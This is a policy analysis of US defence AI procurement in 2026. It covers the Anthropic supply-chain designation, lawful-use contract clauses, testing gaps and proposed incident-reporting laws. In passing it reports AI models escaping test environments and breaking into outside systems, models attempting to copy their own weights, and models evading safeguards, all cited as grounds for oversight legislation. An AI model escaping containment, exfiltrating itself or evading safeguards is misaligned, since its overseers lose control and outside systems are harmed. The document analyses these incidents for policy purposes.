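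Other orders concern what he called "blockers", including authorizations to operate, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". Officials were to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", and Michael was to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive any requirement not in statute. The board can therefore waive a testing rule that the department wrote for itself but not one that Congress has passed, so members who want a check to last have a good reason to put it in the NDAA.

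Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" among what the strategy treats as blockers. Hegseth's list of blockers does not include it, but he redefined the phrase in a separate passage under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He also told the AI office to report monthly on how fast it was deploying its main projects, and said that future funding would depend mainly on usage and effect on missions. Usage is easy to count, but it is weak evidence that the AI's answers were right.

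The strategy has been hard to carry out. War on the Rocks observed that it left how to meet the 30-day target to later guidance. In his January speech, Hegseth said that Grok would join GenAI.mil "later this month", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Grok did not join until the end of August.

### Trump's June 2026 memorandum

President Trump extended much of this approach to the intelligence agencies on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It replaced a memorandum President Biden signed in October 2024, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

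In the memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system their staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This policy addresses Michael's worry. It also bears on Friedman's question about Musk's control over Grok, because it bars SpaceX from materially changing the government's version on its own. However, only someone who has read SpaceX's contract can tell whether it contains such a clause.

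Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days, but Trump did not require anyone to tell Congress.

The termination rule is itself a way of judging suppliers by their records. Trump was probably thinking of companies that restrict how the military uses their models. But his policies also call for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and an official could plausibly cite them against a developer whose models kept failing. So the disagreement with Warren is partly about which past conduct should count and who decides.

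Trump also barred the agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". EPIC, a privacy group, dismissed the passages on civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The surveillance ban does mostly restate existing law, since it doesn't restrict lawful surveillance. Rocco, from another advocacy group, was more welcoming in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, highlighting the orders to update procurement and the department's directive on autonomous weapons.

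| Order | Issued by | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for "model objectivity" | Hegseth, January 9 | April 9, 2026 |
| "Any lawful use" wording in AI contracts | Hegseth, January 9 | July 8, 2026 |
| First demonstrations of seven "pace-setting" projects | Hegseth, January 9 | July 9, 2026 |
| Updated autonomous weapons directive; policy for governing AI in national security systems; classified annex | Trump, June 5 | September 3, 2026 |
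| Faster purchasing from multiple vendors; standard testing methods; baseline security practices | Trump, June 5 | October 3, 2026 |

### What "any lawful use" permits

Companies that sell AI models usually publish a list of prohibited uses. A lawful-use clause lets the department use a model for anything the law allows, regardless of that list. The clause covers only what the department is permitted to do, so a model may still refuse a request because of its training. In February 2026 Michael described an AI agent that suddenly stops in use because of its maker's built-in safeguards, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon says it's getting its AI providers on 'the same baseline'* (2026). "That's a risk I cannot take," he said, adding that the department's own safeguards must override a company's.

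He also thought no one could write a good list of exceptions. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he recalled telling Anthropic's negotiators, in an account published by Pirate Wires. At the May hearing he said that one existing contract barred the department from battle management, weapons development, directing interceptions and targeting an enemy's military infrastructure. If that description is accurate, the contract ruled out much of what armed forces do in a war. The case also rests on democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's terms of service. Slotkin, who criticized the department on other points, agreed that private companies should not decide the rules.

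Many laws still apply under such a clause. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act governs electronic surveillance for intelligence inside the United States. The Posse Comitatus Act keeps the armed forces out of most domestic policing. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The department also has its own rules, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, an instruction on preventing civilian harm, and a set of ethical principles for AI dating from Trump's first term. Only Congress can change the statutes, but the department can rewrite its own rules, so a use that a directive prevents today could be allowed next year under the same contract.

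Warren objected in her letter of July 6, 2026 that the standard "leaves the door wide open" to violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians. She pointed to two gaps in the law: the department regularly buys commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, and no statute prohibits lethal autonomous weapons in war. AI widens the first gap because a model might take an afternoon to follow thousands of people through purchased location records, which a team of analysts could never do by hand. Common Cause (2026) made a similar point about automated surveillance in a letter to Congress, but added that updating the law is "Congress's job, not a decision to be made in a contract negotiation", which Michael could cite in his own defence.

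The department replies that people remain responsible. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Trump had told Time magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions (Good Morning America, 2026). When Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, asked what policy covers AI that helps find targets, Stanley said the department's rules on lethal force predate AI and apply whatever tools a commander uses.

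That is a reasonable answer about the use of force, because a commander who orders an unlawful strike is responsible for it with or without software. It is much weaker on privacy, because Warren's complaint is that analysing bought data in bulk may be legal, and a promise to obey the law does not address that.

### What officials have said about testing

If the department is to be the judge, it has to rely mainly on its own tests, and it has said little publicly about them. DefenseScoop reported that when the AI office made the 2025 awards, it was "not responding with full transparency" on whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models. In February 2026 Michael told investors that the department had signed those contracts "without a lot of specificity". If the department had not yet decided how it would use the models, it can hardly have tested them for particular military uses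 before signing.

These were prototype agreements, which are meant for trying things out, and Defense One described months of exercises and experiments between the awards and the plans for wider use. Michael also said that the ethical principles, which cover testing as well as development and deployment, remained in force, and that people in a hierarchical department follow written directives, "So that's not an issue." But he was describing the rules, which don't show whether a given model passed the tests they require.

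Stanley had a good opportunity to supply that evidence in May, but he did not describe any test that a commercial model had to pass before deployment. In seven pages of written testimony, he mentioned the department's ability to "test and refine systems in live environments" and reported that his office could now award other transaction agreements in as little as 45 days (the transcript of his spoken remarks has six days). The department did not mention testing in its May 1 release on classified networks either. At the same House hearing, Michael spoke of getting new companies through the process "so they don't get stuck at qualification and testing". He meant defence suppliers generally, including weapons makers, but the remark fits Hegseth's list of blockers.

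The National Security Agency's reported review is the best public sign that somebody tested Grok. The agency is part of the department, so the review supports the claim that the government can examine models for itself. But the reviewers reportedly had concerns, and the department still cleared Grok for classified work. It may have fixed the problems or limited how Grok is used. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether officials acted on the review or ignored it.

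Congress and the White House have both acted as though the department's methods needed work. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the department already uses, according to the research group LawAI. Trump ordered standard testing methods almost a year after the first awards. Neither step would have made much sense if a common method had already existed. In July, Warren asked what internal tests the department runs to compare models from different providers for the same job. Her question is useful because officials could answer it without revealing any test results.

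Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubted that the four commercial models would meet the usual thresholds for critical military systems. She said that cuts had halved the operational testing office, according to the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The Federation of American Scientists saw a similar tension in the "wartime" attitude to testing and warned that "policymakers shouldn't adopt faster than we can test and govern". Neither criticism shows that the department's tests are bad, but with fewer testers, more suppliers and a 30-day deadline, the department has made its claim to be a careful judge harder to believe.

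### The unpublished framework of August 2026

Other parts of the government were also working out how to test frontier models. In early May the administration considered making the Pentagon safety-test models for federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). A day later the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House then told the centre to delete the announcement. Some officials wanted to route testing through the National Security Agency instead, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

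On June 2 Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Michael liked the idea. He said the companies, "even Anthropic", deserved credit for agreeing to it, Military Times reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026).

The matter became more urgent in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Days later, Anthropic reported similar break-ins by its own models. On August 3 the White House said it had finished the framework but would not publish it. The order classified the cyber benchmarks and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework itself. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone",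 according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The next day White House staff met companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Early access would reportedly cover only models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The department could learn from such a narrow review whether a model is dangerous in an attacker's hands, but it would learn much less about whether the model leaks data or gives an intelligence officer false answers.

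Five Democratic senators, among them Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) of August 3. Their main example was a Commerce Department order unrelated to defence purchases. In June the department abruptly ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, and the company had to disable both for everyone. The senators argued for published rules on the ground that customers who can't predict such orders may turn to Chinese models. They wanted a framework in statute, with named decision-makers and a way for companies to appeal.

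A Semafor columnist suggested, more charitably, that the government had little to hide because methods for judging these models barely exist yet. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November the Commerce Department's centre, since renamed, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House had also asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). That leaves less independent testing to compare with the Pentagon's judgement.

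### Republican support in Congress

Republicans on the defence committees have mostly asked how to help the department move faster. At the House hearing, McGuire asked how Congress could help "cut the bureaucracy and the red tape". Rich McCormick of Georgia asked what lawmakers could streamline and said, "Usually it's the government getting in the way of progress." Don Bacon, who chaired the hearing and had helped lead the July 2025 letter to Musk about Grok, opened by asking the witnesses what they had done for combat capability.

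The closest questioning about a particular AI supplier came from Ro Khanna, a Democrat, who asked about Michael's shares in xAI. Michael had sold them in 2026 for roughly five times their earlier value. He testified that another office had signed the 2025 award before he had any authority over it, and that he had recused himself from xAI matters until he sold the shares. Khanna said he was satisfied. The exchange dealt with Michael's impartiality and did not establish what the department had learned about Grok.

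Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa, who chaired the Senate hearing, gave the most considered Republican defence. She said that the whole committee "really supports the direction that we are heading" and that oversight should not be mistaken for opposition. She warned that policy on autonomous weapons had to develop alongside the programmes, and that "this is where we probably lag behind". Michael agreed that the weapons directive "absolutely needs updating".

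Jim Banks was mainly concerned about China when he wrote to Hegseth in March 2026. He wanted the department's new AI steering committee to study Chinese security practices and how someone might sabotage a frontier model, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026). His bill with Gillibrand followed seven months later.

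## The case for limits on use written into the contract

The department wants contracts that permit any lawful use of a model. Supporters of contractual limits argue that the terms of sale matter as much as the supplier's record. In their view, the company that trained a model often knows best which jobs the model cannot yet do well, so it should be able to exclude those jobs in the contract or refuse to sell for them. Anthropic took this position with the Pentagon. By May 2026 it was no longer one of the department's suppliers for classified work, and its two lawsuits have revealed much about how such limits work in practice.

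Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the lawsuits, described Claude's technical and contractual safeguards in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and runs software that watches for harmful activity and can sometimes step in. It also has customers agree to a usage policy, which is the contractual safeguard. In Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the monitoring software only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. Anthropic also could not read the department's prompts, so it would probably have learned from the press if an officer had broken the usage policy.

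### The two uses Anthropic ruled out

Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its terms for the public. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The department accepted those terms for about two years. During that time, its counterintelligence and security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Such a clearance mainly concerns a company's ownership and how well it protects secrets, so it is little evidence of how a model will answer. The vetting does show that the department can examine an AI developer slowly and thoroughly when it chooses to. According to Judge Lin, officials had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

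Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael between December 2025 and March 2026. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He worried that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that Congress never considered when it wrote the existing laws. He also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

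The limit on weapons is based on where the model fails, which the developer knows and the buyer can test. A better model could justify a looser limit. The limit on surveillance depends much more on a view about what the law ought to say. Better models would probably make surveillance more worrying, since they could follow more people at lower cost. A company can more easily justify a limit based on what its product can't do than one meant to fill a gap in privacy law, though it may still decline to help with something it thinks is wrong.

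### How the talks broke down

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Officials said the company would first have to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. The two sides exchanged drafts of contract wording, and their emails stayed polite for months. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

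Meanwhile, both sides argued in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

They met on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's head of policy later described the meeting in a statement to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

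If Anthropic refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because a company can hardly be so dangerous that the department must remove its software if the department also needs that software enough to compel its supply.

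On February 26, Amodei publicly refused to give the department the access it wanted, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" do so. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that current technology could not safely handle some uses.

### The president's order and the designation

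On the afternoon of February 27, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social, his social media platform. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department of Defense and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period.

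Hegseth posted a little over an hour later, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." He said he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude even for unrelated work such as writing advertisements.

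Civilian agencies acted quickly. The Office of Personnel Management immediately blocked access to Claude, the Treasury announced that it was ending all use, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the orders meant for them. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

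The formal designation followed on March 3, under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalized technology industry had left the department open to attack. It covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition also lists sabotage and malicious functions but does not mention an adversary, a difference that became important in court.

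To use section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify the relevant congressional committees. Hegseth sent the notices but did not tell the committees which less intrusive measures he had considered. Congress therefore received a formal but thin explanation when the department excluded a developer, whereas the department had no duty to give Congress one when it made the 2025 awards.

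Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He said the risk had grown when the company insisted on limits beyond the law, sought "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

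Michael was still negotiating, however. On March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." He would probably not have sought a new contract with a company he believed might sabotage military systems. Other officials also kept working with Anthropic. In April, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the department's National Security Agency began using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

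The file behind the designation contained little else. It included an outside vendor's preliminary due diligence report on Anthropic, the kind of check that members of Congress had wanted for xAI. The report was dated February 26, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and Lin found that it contained no evidence for the risks in Michael's memorandum.

### Whether a supplier would hold a veto

The department's best argument is still Michael's worry that a supplier's objections could stop a tool from working in battle. He told the court that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If that is what they proposed, it was a poor idea, because an officer facing an incoming attack cannot wait for a company to return a call. Anthropic had offered the exceptions to make its limits more flexible, but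 a limit that the company can waive by phone looks more like a veto than a fixed rule does.

Michael also cited a conversation in which an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Still, an official who heard about the conversation second-hand might reasonably have wondered whether Anthropic would object next time.

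Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made a more careful version of the department's case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". He objected to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to end a contract or not to sign one, but a much weaker reason to tell an unrelated supplier, such as a boot maker, which chatbot it may use.

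The department said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. Its objection therefore makes most sense as a refusal to let a supplier decide what terms such as "mass surveillance" mean. If analysts ran Claude over location records that the department had bought legally, Anthropic might consider that a breach while the department considered it routine intelligence work.

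Anthropic's best argument is that the department could always refuse the contract. The company's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) begins by conceding that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, repeated the point before the appeals judges in May, saying that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On this view, a limit in a contract is part of what is for sale, like the price, and a buyer who dislikes it should buy from someone else.

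The company also had no practical means of exercising a veto. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The model does not change on its own, and Anthropic has to train a replacement to update it. Before the replacement goes into use, the department and its cloud providers test it with prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic supplied this evidence, and the government did not rebut it. It describes the department's testing more fully than the department's officials did at the May hearings.

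The government's lawyers replied that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", before delivery, whatever its contract said. Any developer could do this, and testers might miss it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, so its lawyers were left arguing that they did not trust this particular company. If hidden changes are the worry, the department needs better testing of every supplier's models. A lawful-use clause would not help, because a company willing to tamper with its product would sign one.

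### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under section 4713.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | March 26, 2026: blocked the designation for the time being | April 8, 2026: refused to suspend the designation |
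| Main ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| What followed | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Lin decided almost everything in Anthropic's favour. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before they acted. She relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had written of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed the company's statements to the press among the risks. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

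Lin rejected one broad claim, that Trump had exceeded his powers as president, and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also said the department may pick any AI supplier it likes. So a company that wins on her reasoning keeps its reputation and other customers but doesn't get its contract back.

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the supply of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the court upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

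CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the judges disagreed mainly about the meaning of a few verbs. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the system so as to "deny" or disrupt its operation. Anthropic said Congress meant hostile acts. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. They did not require a bad motive, because they considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

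Henderson thought Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who work by deception. Under the wider reading, she said, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. This is the most important result of the case for anyone who wants limits on use in contracts. While the ruling stands, a supplier that asks for such a limit could lose the sale and also be designated a supply chain risk because of the limit itself.

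The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different laws and only section 3252 requires an adversary. But the courts clearly disagree about the Constitution. Lin found retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits and gave him far more deference on national security. Its view is easier to defend if the designation was really about reliability in wartime, but Michael's friendly email of March 4 is hard to reconcile with that.

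After Lin's August ruling, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. His statement had a legal basis, though it sounded defiant, because the section 4713 designation was still in force. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision.

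On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including one before all of its active judges. It argued that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

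As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear the case and still rule against Anthropic. At the start of December 2026, the company had a judgment in its favour under one law but remained designated under the other.

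### How members of Congress responded

AI suppliers are usually criticised for having too few safeguards, but defence officials thought Anthropic had too many. Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum the day after Axios reported that Grok would enter classified systems. Within a week, the department was excluding Anthropic and expanding its use of xAI, Grok's developer, whose safeguards critics thought inadequate.

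As far as anyone could see, xAI lost no defence work over Grok's antisemitic posts, while two sentences in Anthropic's usage policy put billions of dollars of the company's revenue at risk. The department could answer that the posts appeared on a public website, whereas a restriction on use affects soldiers directly. That distinction is fair, but the difference in treatment still gives other developers more reason to loosen their terms than to improve their testing.

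Strict terms do not prove that a product is safe. Anthropic kept limits that, according to Hegseth, no other vendor had asked for, yet in July 2026 it had to report that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. A buyer who looked only at usage policies would have missed those break-ins, but incident records alone don't show what uses a supplier will permit.

Democrats were the most openly critical, though they did not all take Anthropic's side. Warren defended the company's limits and Peters questioned its exclusion, but Slotkin agreed with the department that companies should not write the rules. Her position is probably the hardest for Anthropic to answer, because she also shared its worries about AI in war.

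Republicans on the defence committees mostly backed the department's direction. The Banks–Gillibrand bill later brought the parties together on the narrower subject of what suppliers must tell the department. Vincent reported that Gillibrand told DefenseScoop the Pentagon was moving to deploy powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". Banks spoke of giving the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". A senator could support the bill without taking a view on what the department may do with a model. Other members have proposed putting limits on military use into law.

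### Warren's letters of July 6, 2026

Warren wrote about contract terms to Hegseth and the chief executives of seven technology companies with AI on classified networks. She asked all of them how the agreements limited the use of AI in military operations, surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk. She requested unclassified replies by July 20.

Her letter to Hegseth was sharper. She said the department had given "virtually no details" when it announced the May agreements, despite earlier requests from Congress, and had not explained how it planned to use the tools or what safeguards would prevent mistakes. She also accused the department of using its talks with other suppliers to press Anthropic into dropping its limits.

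That last charge is plausible, but it describes ordinary bargaining, since any buyer with several sellers can tell one that the rest have agreed. The pressure became unusual only when Hegseth added a designation that threatened the company's other business.

Warren told the chief executives that she supported giving service members advanced technology. She was concerned, however, that their companies might have given officials "free rein to engage in domestic surveillance", including surveillance of people exercising their legal rights, or to build weapons that select targets without human intervention. She asked each company for information about its agreement, including its safeguards against government surveillance of the public and harm to civilians. Without the full contracts, she wrote, it was "impossible to assess any safeguards and prohibitions that may exist".

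In these letters, unlike her earlier ones about Grok, she put the same questions to companies with very different reputations, so a complete set of answers would let readers compare their terms. She asked for unclassified replies, which readers would need to make that comparison. That request should have been easy to meet in part, because a company can say whether its contract prohibits mass surveillance without describing any operations.

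But the companies had a reason to be careful about replying. In his memorandum, Michael had counted Anthropic's public statements against the company. A chief executive who read the memorandum might well have concluded that discussing contract terms with a critic of the Pentagon was a commercial risk.

### OpenAI and a model that refuses less

Some documents were released in September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Udinmwen (2026), in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, reported that they concerned a request for OpenAI technology that would refuse fewer commands. The wording of the contract was in dispute. The request fits what Michael had been saying since February about models that stop working because of their makers' safeguards.

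It also concerns a different kind of limit from the two that Anthropic defended. A lawful-use clause does not stop a model from refusing, so a department that wants help with every lawful task also has to negotiate over refusals.

It can be reasonable to want a model that refuses fewer requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Military users can have the same problem with a model built for the public.

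The risk depends on how broadly a developer removes refusals. A developer can train a model to answer doctors' questions about nerve agents and still have it refuse to compile lists of protesters. If the developer instead trains the model to rarely refuse any request, it removes a check that does not depend on the user's good faith, and that check would matter most under a lawful-use clause. Members of Congress judging such a request should therefore ask which refusals the department wanted OpenAI to remove and whether anyone tested the model afterwards.

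OpenAI said in 2025 that every use must fit its usage policies, but it has since accepted "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Amodei attacked OpenAI's limits in a memo to his staff just after OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon in February. The Information, a technology news site, later published the memo. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" for the models, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. His verdict deserves some caution because he was a competitor who had lost the department's business hours earlier. A technical safeguard that OpenAI controlled could in principle do more than Anthropic's usage policy, which Anthropic had no means of enforcing. Its effect depends on whether the department can have it switched off, and on whether OpenAI's usage policies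 still apply when they prohibit something the law permits.

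## The case for requiring AI suppliers to report incidents by law

A usage policy limits what the department may do with a model, but it doesn't show officials what has gone wrong at the company that made the model. Senators from both parties want the law to require suppliers to report such incidents for as long as they hold a contract. A supplier's safety record would then consist of reports filed under common rules, rather than what members of Congress could piece together from news stories and screenshots.

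Unlike the letters about Grok, a legal duty to report incidents would cover OpenAI, Google and SpaceX alike. It would not have stopped xAI from getting a contract in July 2025, because the duty begins only once a company has one. But officials would have had incident reports to read before they widened Grok's role in early 2026.

### Why Banks and Gillibrand agree

Banks's interest in incident reporting grew out of his concern about China. On May 13, 2026, he wrote to five senior officials, including the secretaries of state and the Treasury, about Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities. In the letter, which his office published in *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), he asked which incidents developers should have to report as soon as they discover them. His examples were China's theft of an advanced model's weights, a model's attempt to copy its own weights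 elsewhere, and unexpected behaviour that endangers national security. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief can use them to run the model on other computers and try to remove its maker's safeguards.

He doubted that promises would be enough. He wrote that a company might decide "for financial or political reasons" to withhold information or access from the government, and asked what policies would address that risk. This is the simplest argument for a law, and it applies to the White House's testing framework, which companies join voluntarily.

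Banks was also worried about Chinese nationals who work at the companies, as Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes. Nationality is a crude guide to who will steal, since a spy can bribe an American engineer too. A list of who can access the weights would help the department regardless of the thief's nationality.

On June 2 Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which focuses on how the military uses AI. Before the department used AI in a high-consequence role, such as support for lethal targeting, an official of roughly under-secretary rank or higher would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested the system realistically. A named person or chain of command would answer for each such use. The department would normally have to notify the Armed Services Committees 15 days before the first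 deployment and summarize the tests. Warren had requested something similar but received no public answer. The bill would also limit autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. For Gillibrand, reports from suppliers are one part of holding officials to account.

The two senators can support the same bill because the same events worry them for different reasons. If a spy copied a model's weights, Banks would want to stop the theft, while Gillibrand would want an explanation from both the supplier and the department. A model that evaded its safeguards would worry both, since Banks had also asked whether anyone can yet keep powerful AI systems under control. They can agree on this without settling what the military may use a model for.

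Their joint bill is closer to Banks's concerns, though. It is called the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, and the passage Vincent quotes concerns risks "arising from the security practices of such contractors". Suppliers would also have to report "concerning" behaviour by their models, such as evading safeguards or acting autonomously without being prompted. The bill would give officials a good record of thefts and loss of control, but it might miss offensive output such as Grok's praise of Hitler.

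### Four drafts of the same idea

The House produced the first draft in May 2026, when a subcommittee of its Armed Services Committee published its part of the defence bill, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Section 1501 would set up a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, works outside its approved guardrails or performs much worse than it should, and near misses count too. The programme would cover AI inside the department, such as a tool that misidentifies vehicles in drone footage, so it probably wouldn't cover a theft at a developer's office.

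Troops, civilian staff and contractors at any tier could report in good faith, and the department could not punish them for the report alone. In the most serious cases, officials would need a written plan and confirmation that any fixes were in place before continuing to use the system. These rules resemble those in aviation, where pilots can report near misses confidentially. But the subcommittee gave suppliers a protected way to report without clearly ordering them to use it. The defence secretary would have to "require prompt reporting", but the drafters did not specify who must report or set a deadline.

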